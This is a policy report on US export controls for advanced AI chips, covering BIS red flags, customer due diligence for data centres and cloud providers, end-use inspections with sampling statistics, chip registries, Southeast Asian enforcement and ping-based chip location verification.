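A company selling finished chips or servers has fewer fixed rules to follow. BIS has long told exporters to watch for red flags and not to discourage customers from volunteering awkward information. A seller that notices a red flag has to ask about the end use, the end user and the final destination. If the answers don't resolve the concern, it should ask BIS for advice or apply for a licence.

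In May 2025, BIS published a list of red flags specifically for advanced AI chips. According to BIS and the law-firm summaries *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule* and Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden era AI diffusion rule*, they include:

- a customer that had never received advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls began
- a company with little or no online presence
- an unknown installation address, or a residential one
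- a sudden jump in orders
- a customer whose headquarters, or whose parent's headquarters, the seller cannot identify
- a data centre that cannot confirm it has the power, cooling and space to run the chips
- a cloud company that cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

The last of these was already a red flag eighteen months before BIS restricted large-scale rentals. Renting to a Chinese company was usually legal then, but BIS wanted sellers to consider whether the chips might be used for military or weapons work.

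BIS also recommended that sellers check when the customer was incorporated and who owns it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bureau of Industry and Security adopted industry guidance on preventing diversion*. A&O Shearman's *AI diffusion rule rescinded* adds that they should obtain a written statement that the end user is authorised to operate at the data centre and that the site can run the servers. They should also visit the site or send independent certified auditors.

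The guidance places particular emphasis on sites that can run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) identifies this as a new threshold. Ten megawatts would power about 980 eight-chip H100 servers at full load, roughly ten times the capacity (12,000,000 TPP) that now requires a licence when the users are Chinese companies. A seller that carefully checked only sites above 10 megawatts could therefore miss some very large rentals.

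A customer can also clear several of these red flags by signing a statement. If a cloud company admits that it cannot rule out Chinese users, the seller has to investigate, but a false promise that it has none removes that red flag. BIS recommends the site visit, which is much harder to pass with a lie, but does not require it.

Even so, ignoring the recommendations is risky. Under the EAR's knowledge test, a seller who saw a published red flag and shipped anyway would struggle to plead ignorance. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS lays groundwork for more high probability based enforcement* suggests that BIS was preparing to bring more cases on this basis.

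Checking the customer's parent company is closer to a firm obligation, because exporting to a customer with a Chinese ultimate parent can require a licence wherever the customer is. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits* concludes from later BIS guidance that exporters must find out where the customer is headquartered and where its ultimate parent is located before they ship.

### Data centres

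Under the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in China and the other listed countries. Lawyers were already telling data centres to investigate their customers before the rule. In February, Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) described data centres, their customers and their suppliers as being on the "front lines" of national security law.

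The phrase "any direct or indirect ownership" covers much more than the licensing test. A Thai start-up that is 5% owned by a Shanghai investment fund does not have its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, so its rental may not count towards the threshold, but the data centre is still expected to find out about the fund. That seems sensible for a large customer, since a small stake can be part of a larger, less visible relationship, but it would be excessive for a customer renting a single server.

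Data centre operators have better information about users than chip sellers do, because they hold the rental contracts, payment records and account data. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. If an operator ran that computing in one hall with its own network, an auditor could count the chips there instead of working out which part of a shared system those customers used.

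A data centre can also ask the US government to vet it in advance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened an existing programme for trusted foreign companies, known as validated end users, to data centres in certain countries. Exporters can supply an approved data centre under one general authorisation instead of applying for a licence for each order (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). Applicants to the wider programme must disclose their identity and ownership, explain how they will keep records, and certify that they will follow its rules. A committee of officials from several departments reviews applications.

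The AI Diffusion Rule changed the programme in January 2025 and added baseline security obligations from January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). BIS never enforced that rule and has rescinded it, so the programme's 2024 version is presumably still in force.

Advance vetting has an advantage over leaving the checks to sellers, because officials can use intelligence that no seller has and don't profit from the sale. But BIS has to do the work, and its licensing staff has barely grown in a decade.

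### Chinese buyers of H200s

The most detailed KYC conditions apply to sales to China itself. Under the January 2026 policy, BIS will consider applications to export chips, including Nvidia's H200, that have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must describe the buyer's KYC procedures to BIS, and those procedures must keep military users, companies on the Entity List and other barred parties from using the chips remotely.

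If the buyer rents the chips out, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires the exporter to verify two further promises. One is that the buyer and its cloud customers won't give barred parties remote access, even indirectly, to any algorithm trained on the chips. The other is that they won't transfer the weights of a model trained on the chips to an end user not disclosed on the licence, unless BIS agrees.

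Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Read literally, the condition on weights would require a company that trained a model on rented H200s in Shanghai to get BIS's permission before doing so. The condition would also be hard to enforce, because a file of weights does not normally show which chips produced it.

The exporter must list the intended remote users, which is more than any seller has to provide for an ordinary sale. The list gives BIS names to check, but the exporter depends on others for those names, and the buyer may find new customers after the chips arrive. The exporter must therefore vouch for information about people it has never dealt with. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* warns of the compliance burden and "certification risk" for exporters.

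### American cloud providers

The idea of applying KYC rules to computing power predates most of these measures. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, published in October 2023, the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require cloud providers to identify customers who used enough computing power to develop the most advanced AI models, keep records on them and report high-risk cases. Customers below the threshold would be largely unaffected. They argued that cloud access was easier to control precisely than chip sales, because a provider can limit how much computing each customer gets.

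In January 2024, BIS proposed similar requirements for American companies that rent out computing power. They would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers and the people who owned them, and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. They would also have had to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity.

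The proposal rested on two executive orders, from 2021 and 2023. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the main basis for the reports on AI training. The 2021 order concerned foreign hackers who used American cloud services, and it could still support the identity checks. But without a final rule, American providers have no general duty under the proposal to identify foreign customers.

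Since then, BIS has adopted parts of Egan and Heim's approach for other companies, including a threshold based on computing power in the November 2026 rule and KYC procedures in the H200 conditions. But American providers still do not have to make the regular reports that Egan and Heim wanted, so the US government has arguably imposed stricter duties on a data centre in Johor than on one in Virginia.

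### Checking an invented cloud company

Suppose Mayon Compute, an invented cloud company in Manila, wants to buy 500 servers with eight B200 chips each. At $500,000 per server, the order is worth $250 million. The US requires a licence for every shipment of advanced chips to some countries, but the Philippines is not one of them. If Mayon has no Chinese parent company and will not rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, the seller can ship the servers without a licence.

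The seller asks for documents and finds the following:

| Check | What the seller finds | What this proves | What it leaves to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Mayon was founded 14 months ago | The company legally exists | Whether it has a real business |
| Owners | A Manila businessman holds 60% and a Singapore company 40% | The names of the registered shareholders | Whether they hold the shares for somebody else |
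| Ultimate parent | A signed statement that Mayon has no Chinese parent; the Singapore company belongs to one in the British Virgin Islands | A Mayon director has accepted responsibility for the statement | Who owns the British Virgin Islands company |
| Funding | $5 million of its own money, a $200 million loan from Hong Kong and a $45 million advance from a customer | Mayon can pay | What the lender and the customer get in return |
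| Data centre | A lease and a grid connection for 12 megawatts, which the landlord and electricity company confirm | Mayon has the space and power | Whether the servers will be installed there and stay there |
| Customers | A Singapore reseller has booked 80% of the chips | Who will pay Mayon | Who will use the chips |

The data-centre evidence is the most reassuring. The 500 servers would draw about 7.2 megawatts at full load, or about 9.3 with 30% added for cooling and other overheads, so the site is big enough. The seller also checked directly with the landlord and the electricity company, neither of which has much reason to lie for Mayon. If the lease had been for only 2 megawatts, the seller should have asked where most of the servers were going.

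Mayon's age is a weak signal. It did not exist before October 2022, so it cannot have bought advanced chips before then, but the same is true of every cloud company founded since. A seller that refused all of them would turn away many honest customers.

The financing is more informative. Mayon is putting up 2% of the price and a Hong Kong lender is providing 80%. US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, but a loan does not make the lender Mayon's parent company. The seller should read the loan agreement, especially the default terms. If the lender can take the servers when Mayon misses a payment, the chips could pass to a Chinese company even if no one lied at the time of the sale.

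The biggest gap is that the seller does not know who the reseller's customers are, and Mayon may not know either. The reseller has booked 3,200 of the 4,000 chips, nearly ten times the threshold. The seller could reasonably ask it for a list of its largest customers and contact some of them. If the reseller refuses, the seller should turn down the order or ask BIS for a licence. It should do the same if Mayon won't reveal who owns the British Virgin Islands company.

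A thorough seller could do all of this in a few weeks. It would then have good evidence about the building, fair evidence about the money and poor evidence about the users.

### Where the checks stop

#### Nominee owners

A nominee is someone who holds shares on another person's behalf. If a Manila businessman holds shares in a customer as a nominee for a company in Shenzhen, the customer's share register will be accurate but won't show the real owner. The seller might notice that he has no experience in computing or could not have afforded his stake, but it cannot force him to explain.

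BIS has acknowledged the general problem of "opaque ownership structures and limited access to accurate ownership data", according to Kharon, a company that sells such data. The comment accompanied BIS's suspended 2025 rule on affiliates, which would cover any business in which listed companies together hold at least 50%, such as one owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another. The rule would also make a significant minority stake held by a listed company a red flag. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adopts 50% ‘Affiliates’ Rule Across Entity List* describes a new "affirmative duty" for exporters to work out the size of such stakes. Even if the rule were in force, it would not help a seller who has the wrong owner's name.

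#### Resellers

Each reseller in the chain is another company whose records the chip seller has no right to see. Mayon could require the reseller to identify its customers, and the reseller could require the same of any smaller resellers it supplies. But this works only if every company passes the information on honestly, and each has a reason not to name its best customers to a supplier that might approach them directly. One practical answer would be to let the reseller disclose its customers to an independent auditor or to BIS rather than to its competitors.

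#### Changes after the sale

A KYC check describes a company only at the time of the check. If a Beijing company bought Mayon a year later, Mayon would need a licence to receive more chips, but it would already have 4,000. It is less clear whether the sale would count as a transfer of those chips, since the same company would still hold them in the same building. BIS handles this better for approved chip designers, who must promptly report any material change in the facts they gave when they applied. A seller could include a similar duty and a right to inspect the site in its contract with Mayon, but its main sanction would be to withhold future deliveries and technical support.

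#### The seller's own interest

The company that checks a customer earns money only if the customer passes. On a $250 million order, a salesperson's bonus may depend on the compliance department's answer. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that senior people worked to remove compliance holds. Nvidia's chief executive could not tell Congress what checks the company had made on Megaspeed.

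The knowledge test can discourage sellers from investigating their customers, because a thorough investigation may uncover something that stops the sale, while a few standard questions may leave the seller honestly ignorant. The ban on wilful blindness deals with the worst cases, but it is hard to prove that a seller who asked some questions should have asked more.

### How banks check their customers

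Banks have faced the same problem for decades, because criminals use shell companies and nominees to move money. American banks must verify who their customers are. Since 2018, they have generally also had to identify every person who owns at least 25% of a company that opens an account, plus one person who controls it. But a bank can usually accept what a customer tells it about its owners unless it has reason to doubt it, so banks are not much better placed than chip sellers to know who owns their customers.

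The bigger differences come after the customer opens the account. A bank must keep watching for unusual transactions and report suspicious ones to FinCEN, part of the Treasury Department. It may not tell the customer about the report, and the law protects it from lawsuits for making one. Government examiners regularly visit banks, read customer files and test whether the checks work.

Chip sellers have no general duty to report a suspicious customer. A seller can turn down an order and say nothing, leaving the buyer free to try elsewhere. If Super Micro had been required to file a confidential report when it stopped dealing with Megaspeed in February 2025, BIS could have asked Nvidia about its sales straight away. BIS can investigate exporters and demand records, but it does not examine every large seller on a regular schedule, the way bank regulators examine banks.

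Copying the banking system would not solve everything. Banks and other financial businesses, including casinos and money-transfer companies, filed about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in fiscal 2023, far more than investigators could follow up properly. Businesses file many of these reports to protect themselves. Examiners can also miss serious failures for years. TD Bank left most of its transactions unmonitored, and in 2024 it pleaded guilty to breaking money-laundering laws and agreed to pay about $3 billion.

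Such reports are more promising in the chip trade, which has far fewer customers and much larger orders. Even a small agency could handle a few hundred reports a year on purchases worth tens of millions of dollars. Banks can also help. Since 2022, the Treasury and Commerce departments have asked them to flag payments that may be linked to export-control evasion, and Mayon's bank would see the $200 million arrive from Hong Kong even if Mayon didn't tell the seller about it.

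### Industry's objections

Companies object first to the cost, and BIS's estimates are little help in judging it. The agency expected the January 2026 policy to bring 100 more licence applications a year and add 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application. That is too little time to include investigating a Chinese buyer's remote users.

Investigating a customer costs proportionally more on a small deal. If a thorough investigation of Mayon cost $100,000, it would add 0.04% to the price of the order, but the same investigation would cost more than three times what Shenzhen University paid to rent Amazon's cloud. This is a good argument for Egan and Heim's idea of a threshold, with a basic identity check below it and a thorough investigation above it. Smaller data centres in Southeast Asia may find even that difficult, since many have never needed an export-control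 department. Wang (2026), in *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers*, warned in August that restrictions on remote use could increase their compliance requirements.

Privacy was a common objection to the 2024 proposal. Cloud companies hold sensitive data for their customers, and some customers would not want a foreign government to know what they rent. Data-protection laws in Europe and elsewhere may also limit what a provider can collect or share. But a provider can check a customer's name, owners and source of funds without looking at the customer's data. Checking what the customer is computing is much more intrusive. The exception for recommender systems in the November 2026 rule may lead providers to do this, because they need to know whether a Chinese customer's work qualifies.

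The companies' third concern is lost business. A customer who dislikes one provider's questions can go to another that asks fewer, so a strict provider may lose sales without denying anyone computing power. This objection applied especially to the 2024 proposal, because it covered American providers and their resellers but not their foreign competitors. The November 2026 rule reduces the problem by applying to data centres with controlled chips in every other country. It does not help a provider whose competitor uses Chinese chips or is willing to accept false answers.

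## How do inspectors check where chips are, and how many can they check?

US officials who doubt a customer's papers can inspect the chips in person. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carried out 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. These covered every kind of product that BIS controls, not just AI chips. Only 54 took place before shipment. The other 97% took place after the goods had left the seller, so an officer could discover a loss but not prevent it.

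### An end-use check from start to finish

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which examined controls on Russia and Belarus, describes five steps:

1. An analyst at BIS searches shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky shipments and buyers, and submits a choice for approval.
2. The analyst notifies the foreign government, the company or both. The visiting official then arranges a date with the US embassy and the host government.
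3. The official visits the site, looks for the goods and collects evidence.
4. The analyst records the result and recommends a rating, and a supervisor makes the final decision.
5. If the result is bad, the analyst adds the companies to a watch list and, in some cases, opens a lead for investigators.

Export control officers, who are BIS staff posted to US embassies and consulates, make about 88% of the visits. Pairs of special agents from the United States cover some of the countries without an officer. Other embassy staff can carry out checks, but GAO warned in a review of firearms exports that relying on non-specialists could make monitoring inconsistent.

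American officials cannot inspect a data centre in Malaysia or China without the company's agreement, and the host government can stop the visit. A company usually has a good reason to agree, because refusing puts its future supplies at risk.

Before the visit, the analyst tries to get the licence, the export declaration, the invoice, the air waybill or bill of lading, and a description or photographs of the goods. For AI servers, the officer can compare the serial numbers on the seller's invoice with those on the machines, count the racks, and see whether the servers are running. The officer then recommends one of three ratings. "Favourable" means the buyer is using the goods as the licence and the rules allow. "Unfavourable" means there are signs of a violation, such as missing goods. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because nobody could find the company.

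The auditors found problems at several of these steps. Most of the eight analysts they interviewed did not say they used BIS's official priorities for choosing targets, and one was not familiar with them. One analyst searched the past 12 months of transactions, while another searched the past five years. The analysts learned of rule changes, including the October 2022 controls on AI chips, by email. Of the 157 checks the auditors reviewed, 111 had no shipping papers or evidence from the visit in BIS's case system. The analysts later produced documents for 79 of them, but in seven cases they could not find even the officer's trip report.

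These gaps would matter a great deal in a case like Super Micro's, where prosecutors allege that the conspirators showed inspectors replica servers. A supervisor who sees only a written summary is unlikely to notice anything wrong in the photographs.

### When a check fails or a company refuses

An unfavourable result should lead to an investigation and put the company on the watch list, which means closer screening of future licence applications. After an unverified result, BIS can also put the company on its public Unverified List. Exporters then cannot use licence exceptions for that company, and they need a signed statement from it before they ship goods that require no licence.

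Since October 2022, if a check has not happened within 60 days of a request, BIS begins the process of adding the company to the Unverified List (JD Supra, *New BIS Policy Cracks Down*). After another 60 days without a check, it can move the company to the much stricter Entity List. This applies even if the host government is responsible for the delay, so a government that blocks visits puts its own companies at risk of being listed.

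The policy seems to have worked in China. The Chinese government had scheduled no checks for over two years, then allowed more than 90 in seven months, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China* (2023). A BIS official credited the new policy. Checks in China have become more important for AI chips since January 2026, when BIS made it possible to sell H200s there.

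However, the threat depends on BIS being willing to use the Entity List. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that BIS had added no companies since 9 October 2025. She also cited reports that it had declined to add more than 100 companies flagged as security risks. Warren is the committee's senior Democrat and a critic of the administration, but a nine-month gap is easy to verify. A Chinese company deciding whether to admit an inspector would probably have noticed it. According to Lokmat Times, David Peters, who runs enforcement at BIS, told Congress in February that he had "not yet seen evidence" of long delays to checks in China.

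BIS does not always follow up when a check goes badly. In the Russia and Belarus cases, analysts opened no lead after seven of 38 unfavourable checks and left 15 of 94 unverified parties off the watch list. One party was added almost two years late. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), a separate review of China and Hong Kong, found that 23 of 642 planned checks over five years had never happened. BIS managers learned this from the auditors. The goods in those 23 cases were worth only $1.75 million, less than the price of six H100 servers, so BIS did not miss a large shipment of AI chips this way. But the same staff and computer system would handle a check on a large shipment, so that check could be missed too.

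### How many checks can BIS make?

BIS had 11 export control officers abroad in fiscal 2022 and 2023, and a member of Congress gave the same number in February 2026. Their posts have included Beijing, Hong Kong, Taipei, Singapore, New Delhi, Dubai, Istanbul, Frankfurt and Helsinki, and each officer also covers neighbouring countries. In 2025, the Center for a New American Security reported that one officer was responsible for all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

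If 11 officers made 88% of the checks in fiscal 2025, they averaged about 147 each, or three a week. That pace may be fine for confirming that a factory has received a machine, but it leaves little time to examine a data centre with thousands of servers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now has more money and has asked for much more. The fiscal 2024 figures below come from its *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025). Most of the later ones come from *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), the July testimony to Congress by the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler. The agency-wide totals for 2026 and 2027 come from Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*.

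| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 (requested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole agency | $191 million | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $86 million | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 247 | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 11 | 25 | 65 |

(The 11 officials in the first column are the export control officers already mentioned.) The rise from 11 to 25 between February and July 2026 is suspiciously fast for overseas postings, so the higher number probably counts jobs that Congress has funded, some of which may still be empty. Even the larger enforcement budget is only about 5% of what Company-1, the alleged front in the Super Micro case, spent on servers, and it also has to cover goods ranging from aircraft parts to firearms. BIS told Congress in 2025 that its agents were handling an average of 26 cases each, plus 19 leads.

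BIS selected 174 of about 1.79 million exports to China and Hong Kong for a check in fiscal 2024, or roughly one in 10,000. BIS objects that most exports, such as farm products, are outside its jurisdiction or too harmless to be worth a visit. The objection is fair, and a better ratio would count only high-risk goods. But BIS refused the inspector general's recommendation to work out how many high-risk shipments it needed to check, arguing that a target would encourage staff to rush. Without that estimate, Congress has no good way to judge whether 65 officials would be enough.

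BIS's annual report doesn't say how many advanced chips were exported or how many checks were made on them. King estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents were sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. If a quarter of them are outside the United States, there would be roughly 2,700 for every end-use check BIS made in fiscal 2025, even if every check had been on AI chips.

The number of large sites is much more manageable. The *New York Times* counted 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. If BIS visited each of them twice a year, and every visit took two inspectors a week including preparation and travel, the work would take 340 person-weeks a year, or seven or eight full-time inspectors. BIS could do this with 25 officials abroad, though it would have to neglect other work. Small data centres, distributors and rented warehouses would be harder to cover, because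 there are far more of them and BIS may not know where they are.

### How many servers must an inspector examine?

An inspector doesn't need to look at every chip. If a fraction *p* of a site's chips is missing and the inspector checks *n* of them at random, the probability of finding at least one gap is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With 5% missing, each chip has a 95% chance of being present. The chance that 59 randomly chosen chips are all present is 0.95^59, or just under 5%, so a sample of 59 finds a gap with 95% probability. Smaller losses need much larger samples:

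| Share missing | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of servers an inspector needs to check hardly depends on the size of the site, unless the site is small. At Mayon Compute, the invented Manila company with 500 servers, an inspector would need to check 56 servers to detect a 5% loss and 225 to detect a 1% loss.

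A test for a 5% loss requires checking 59 servers, which two inspectors could do in about five hours at ten minutes per server. A test for a 1% loss requires checking 299, which would take them about 25 hours, or most of a working week. At a site with 36,000 B200s, the size of ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia, an operator could lose 1% of its chips (360 chips, worth about $22 million at the prices assumed earlier) and still have about a 55% chance of passing the test for a 5% loss.

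Smugglers are also more likely to take whole servers than single chips. If an inspector checks 59 chips that are all in the same eight servers, the chance of noticing that 5% of the servers are missing is only about 34%, so the inspector should choose 59 servers rather than 59 chips.

The calculation rests on four assumptions, and a dishonest operator can attack each of them.

Inspectors must draw a random sample of servers from the seller's delivery records, and the operator must then produce each one. If inspectors instead choose from the servers in the racks, the sample can't show whether any are missing. If the operator can steer inspectors towards one hall, the result applies only to that hall.

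Serial numbers must be genuine. If an operator replaces every missing server with a shell that carries a copied label, a check of labels will find nothing, however large the sample. If the fakes cover only half of the missing servers, a 5% loss looks like 2.5% and the sample has to grow from 59 to 119. Switching the servers on is a good defence, since a working server can display its chips' serial numbers on a screen. (Signals that chips could send to an inspector far away are a separate matter.)

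Inspectors should arrive unannounced, but BIS normally arranges its visits in advance, which gives an operator time to borrow servers from another site. Inspectors can make this harder by waiting until they arrive to say which serial numbers they want to see. An operator with advance notice but no list would have to bring back nearly every missing server to be safe. BIS could also visit two sites owned by the same company on the same day, so that the company cannot show the same servers at both.

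Finally, the servers have to stay in place after a site passes inspection, but the operator can sell them the next morning. If visits followed a fixed annual schedule, it would have almost a year to do this before the next one. If BIS came at random times, about once a year on average, an operator that had sold its servers would have roughly a 60% chance of getting through the next six months without a visit. This is a reason to make several short visits a year to valuable sites rather than one long one.

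GAO concluded in 2004 that checks after shipment gave only "limited assurance" about how buyers were using sensitive goods. Better sampling would improve the evidence about where chips are, but not about who rents them.

### Records that could supplement a visit

Records from outside the data centre can help BIS decide where to send inspectors, and some can cover the months between visits. Several kinds of these records already exist, but BIS does not routinely receive all of them.

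| Evidence | Status | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Proposal | Who should have each chip | Relies on owners to report honestly |
| Resale reports | Partly in force | When chips change hands | Cover only some countries and buyers |
| Customs records | Exist | Large, unexplained trade flows | Don't identify individual chips |
| Electricity records | Exist, mostly held by utilities | Whether a site could be running its servers | Too coarse to reveal small losses |
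| Satellite images | Exist | Whether a site has been built | Can't show what is inside |
| Warranty and repair records | Exist, held by manufacturers | Chips that turn up in the wrong country | Smugglers can use unofficial repairers |

A chip registry would work much like a register of cars. The manufacturer would enter each chip's serial number and first buyer, and later owners would have to report sales and moves. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist proposed combining a registry with random inspections in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, a 2023 working paper for the Center for a New American Security. Inspectors need an accurate list to sample from, and owners have little reason to keep their entries accurate unless someone might check.

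A smuggler would not register an illegal sale, but the last registered owner would still be responsible for the chip and would have to explain its absence when an inspector asked to see it. Companies might object that a registry would reveal their customers to competitors, and thieves could use a leaked registry to find expensive equipment. BIS could reduce both risks by keeping the registry confidential. The size of the database should not be a serious obstacle, since many countries keep track of tens of millions of cars.

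The closest existing system is the foundries' quarterly report on "authorised" designers, which began in May 2025, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*. The report leaves out Nvidia's chips, which smugglers want most, because Nvidia is an "approved" designer rather than an "authorised" one.

The November 2026 rule created a limited form of resale reporting in the five countries that BIS considers a diversion risk. According to Morrison Foerster, a resale there needs a licence or, if the buyer is American, a report from the exporter, reexporter or transferor. BIS should therefore receive a record of every lawful resale in those countries. It could start a registry for them by storing the serial numbers in one database, but this would not cover the Philippines or Japan.

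Electricity records are better at exposing a large fraud than a small one. A thousand eight-chip H100 servers draw up to 10.2 megawatts, so if the site never uses more than 2 megawatts, most of the servers are idle, switched off or somewhere else. But removing 50 servers would lower the maximum by only about half a megawatt, which ordinary changes in workload can easily hide. Satellite images are even less precise, but they can show whether a building has the cooling equipment and substation it would need if it held the $2.5 billion worth of servers a company claims to have installed there.

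Repair records may be the most neglected source of evidence. They are useful because AI chips break down often. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would have about 900 faults a year. Not every fault requires a replacement, but a data centre that claims 10,000 busy chips and never contacts the manufacturer is worth inspecting. Smuggled chips also break down. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen were repairing restricted Nvidia chips, one of them handling up to 500 a month. These companies do not send their records to Nvidia, but their customers may still need genuine spare parts, which a manufacturer could try to trace.

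### What host governments can and will do

Unlike BIS, police and customs officers in Singapore and Malaysia can search a building without the owner's consent if local law allows it, and they don't have to arrange a date first. BIS has tried to get more help of this kind through trade agreements. Its annual report states that agreements with several unnamed countries require them to align with US controls and coordinate enforcement.

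Singapore has acted when chip buyers may have broken its own laws. In February 2025, prosecutors there charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. The charges did not depend on US export rules. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said around then that the country objected to evasion but was not legally obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral controls. A buyer who resold chips to China without deceiving anyone might therefore break US law but not Singapore's. After the November 2026 rule, the government said it was discussing the details with US authorities (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*).

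Since 14 July 2025, Malaysia has required companies to get a permit under its Strategic Trade Act before exporting high-performance American AI chips or sending them through the country. The trade ministry also told companies to notify it at least 30 days in advance if they knew or suspected that someone would misuse chips not on Malaysia's control list.

Auditors could use the permits to estimate how many AI servers should still be in Malaysia. If customs officers recorded 10,000 servers entering and the ministry issued permits for 1,000 to leave, about 9,000 should still be there, and inspectors could look for them. But a smuggler can describe AI servers as ordinary computers and never apply for a permit, so the system works only if customs officers open enough boxes. The permit requirement also has no effect on a Chinese company that rents chips in Johor, because those chips never leave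 the country.

Malaysia's position on the November 2026 rule has been less clear. Two days after BIS announced it, the government said data centres must comply with US chip rules, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government was also investigating alleged re-exports and planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington had officially told it what the rule required. On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

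If Malaysia keeps to that distinction, it may help BIS least at the sites where BIS most needs help. American companies in Malaysia already report to BIS and have a lot to lose in the United States, whereas a locally owned data centre with Chinese tenants may have no American business beyond its chips. Malaysia also has a data-centre industry to protect, which has attracted nearly $100 billion of investment since 2021. As a compromise, Malaysian officials could inspect these sites themselves, choosing servers at random from the sellers' records, and give BIS the results without naming lawful customers.

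## Could chips report their own location?

An inspection shows where chips were on the day of the visit. Location verification, in which chips prove their location over a network, could let BIS check thousands of them every day without sending anyone. The most developed method measures how quickly a chip responds to a message, and Nvidia already offers software that does something similar. Congress is close to passing a bill that could make location checks compulsory, although companies might be able to comply without any signal from the chip.

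### How the timing method works

A ping is a short message that one computer sends to another to see how long the reply takes. Ping-based location verification adds proof of which chip replied:

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware. Only that key can produce the signature, but the server can check it without knowing the key.
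3. The chip sends the signed reply.
4. The server stops the clock and confirms that the signature belongs to the right chip.
5. The server converts the delay into the greatest distance the chip could be from it.

Because the number is random, nobody can record a valid answer in advance. An accomplice with a computer next to the server could reply quickly, but could not sign the reply correctly without the key. Forwarding the number to the real chip and waiting for its answer would add a delay that the server would detect.

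Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so:

maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply that takes 1 millisecond comes from a chip at most about 100 kilometres away. The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables don't run in straight lines and network equipment adds delays. Signing time also counts, so a chip that takes an extra millisecond to sign could appear up to 100 kilometres further away.

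An operator can delay a chip's reply but cannot remove the signal's travel time, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is near the server. Erich Grunewald, who researches chip smuggling, explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that officials "can rule out that the chip is further away". A slow reply proves much less, since it might come from a chip in China or from one in Malaysia with a congested connection. It is still a reason to ask questions, especially if the same chips replied quickly the week before.

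The calculation depends on how fast the signal can travel. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that unusually fast private connections could make a chip appear to be somewhere else. Suppose ordinary internet traffic takes 40 milliseconds to make the round trip between a Chinese city and a landmark, and a verifier treats anything under 30 as proof that the chip is outside China. A smuggler in that city with a direct cable that takes 20 would pass. This works only because the verifier relied on typical speeds. A cautious verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum, which some radio links nearly reach, and treat each millisecond of round-trip time as up to 150 kilometres of distance.

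Even with that stricter limit, chips in Singapore are easy to distinguish from chips in China. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a signal's round trip takes about 20 milliseconds through ordinary fibre and at least 13 through any medium. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is not in China. Hanoi is a harder case because it is only about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border. A landmark there would have to receive a reply within about 0.9 milliseconds to rule out China, which probably means putting the server in the same city as the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also identifies borders with restricted countries as places where a verifier may need unusually high accuracy.

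Several landmark servers can together narrow down a chip's location. If a chip answers servers in both Kuala Lumpur and Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it is within 200 kilometres of each. The two cities are about 310 kilometres apart, so the chip must be where the two 200-kilometre circles overlap, an area roughly 90 kilometres wide and 250 kilometres long around southern Malaysia.

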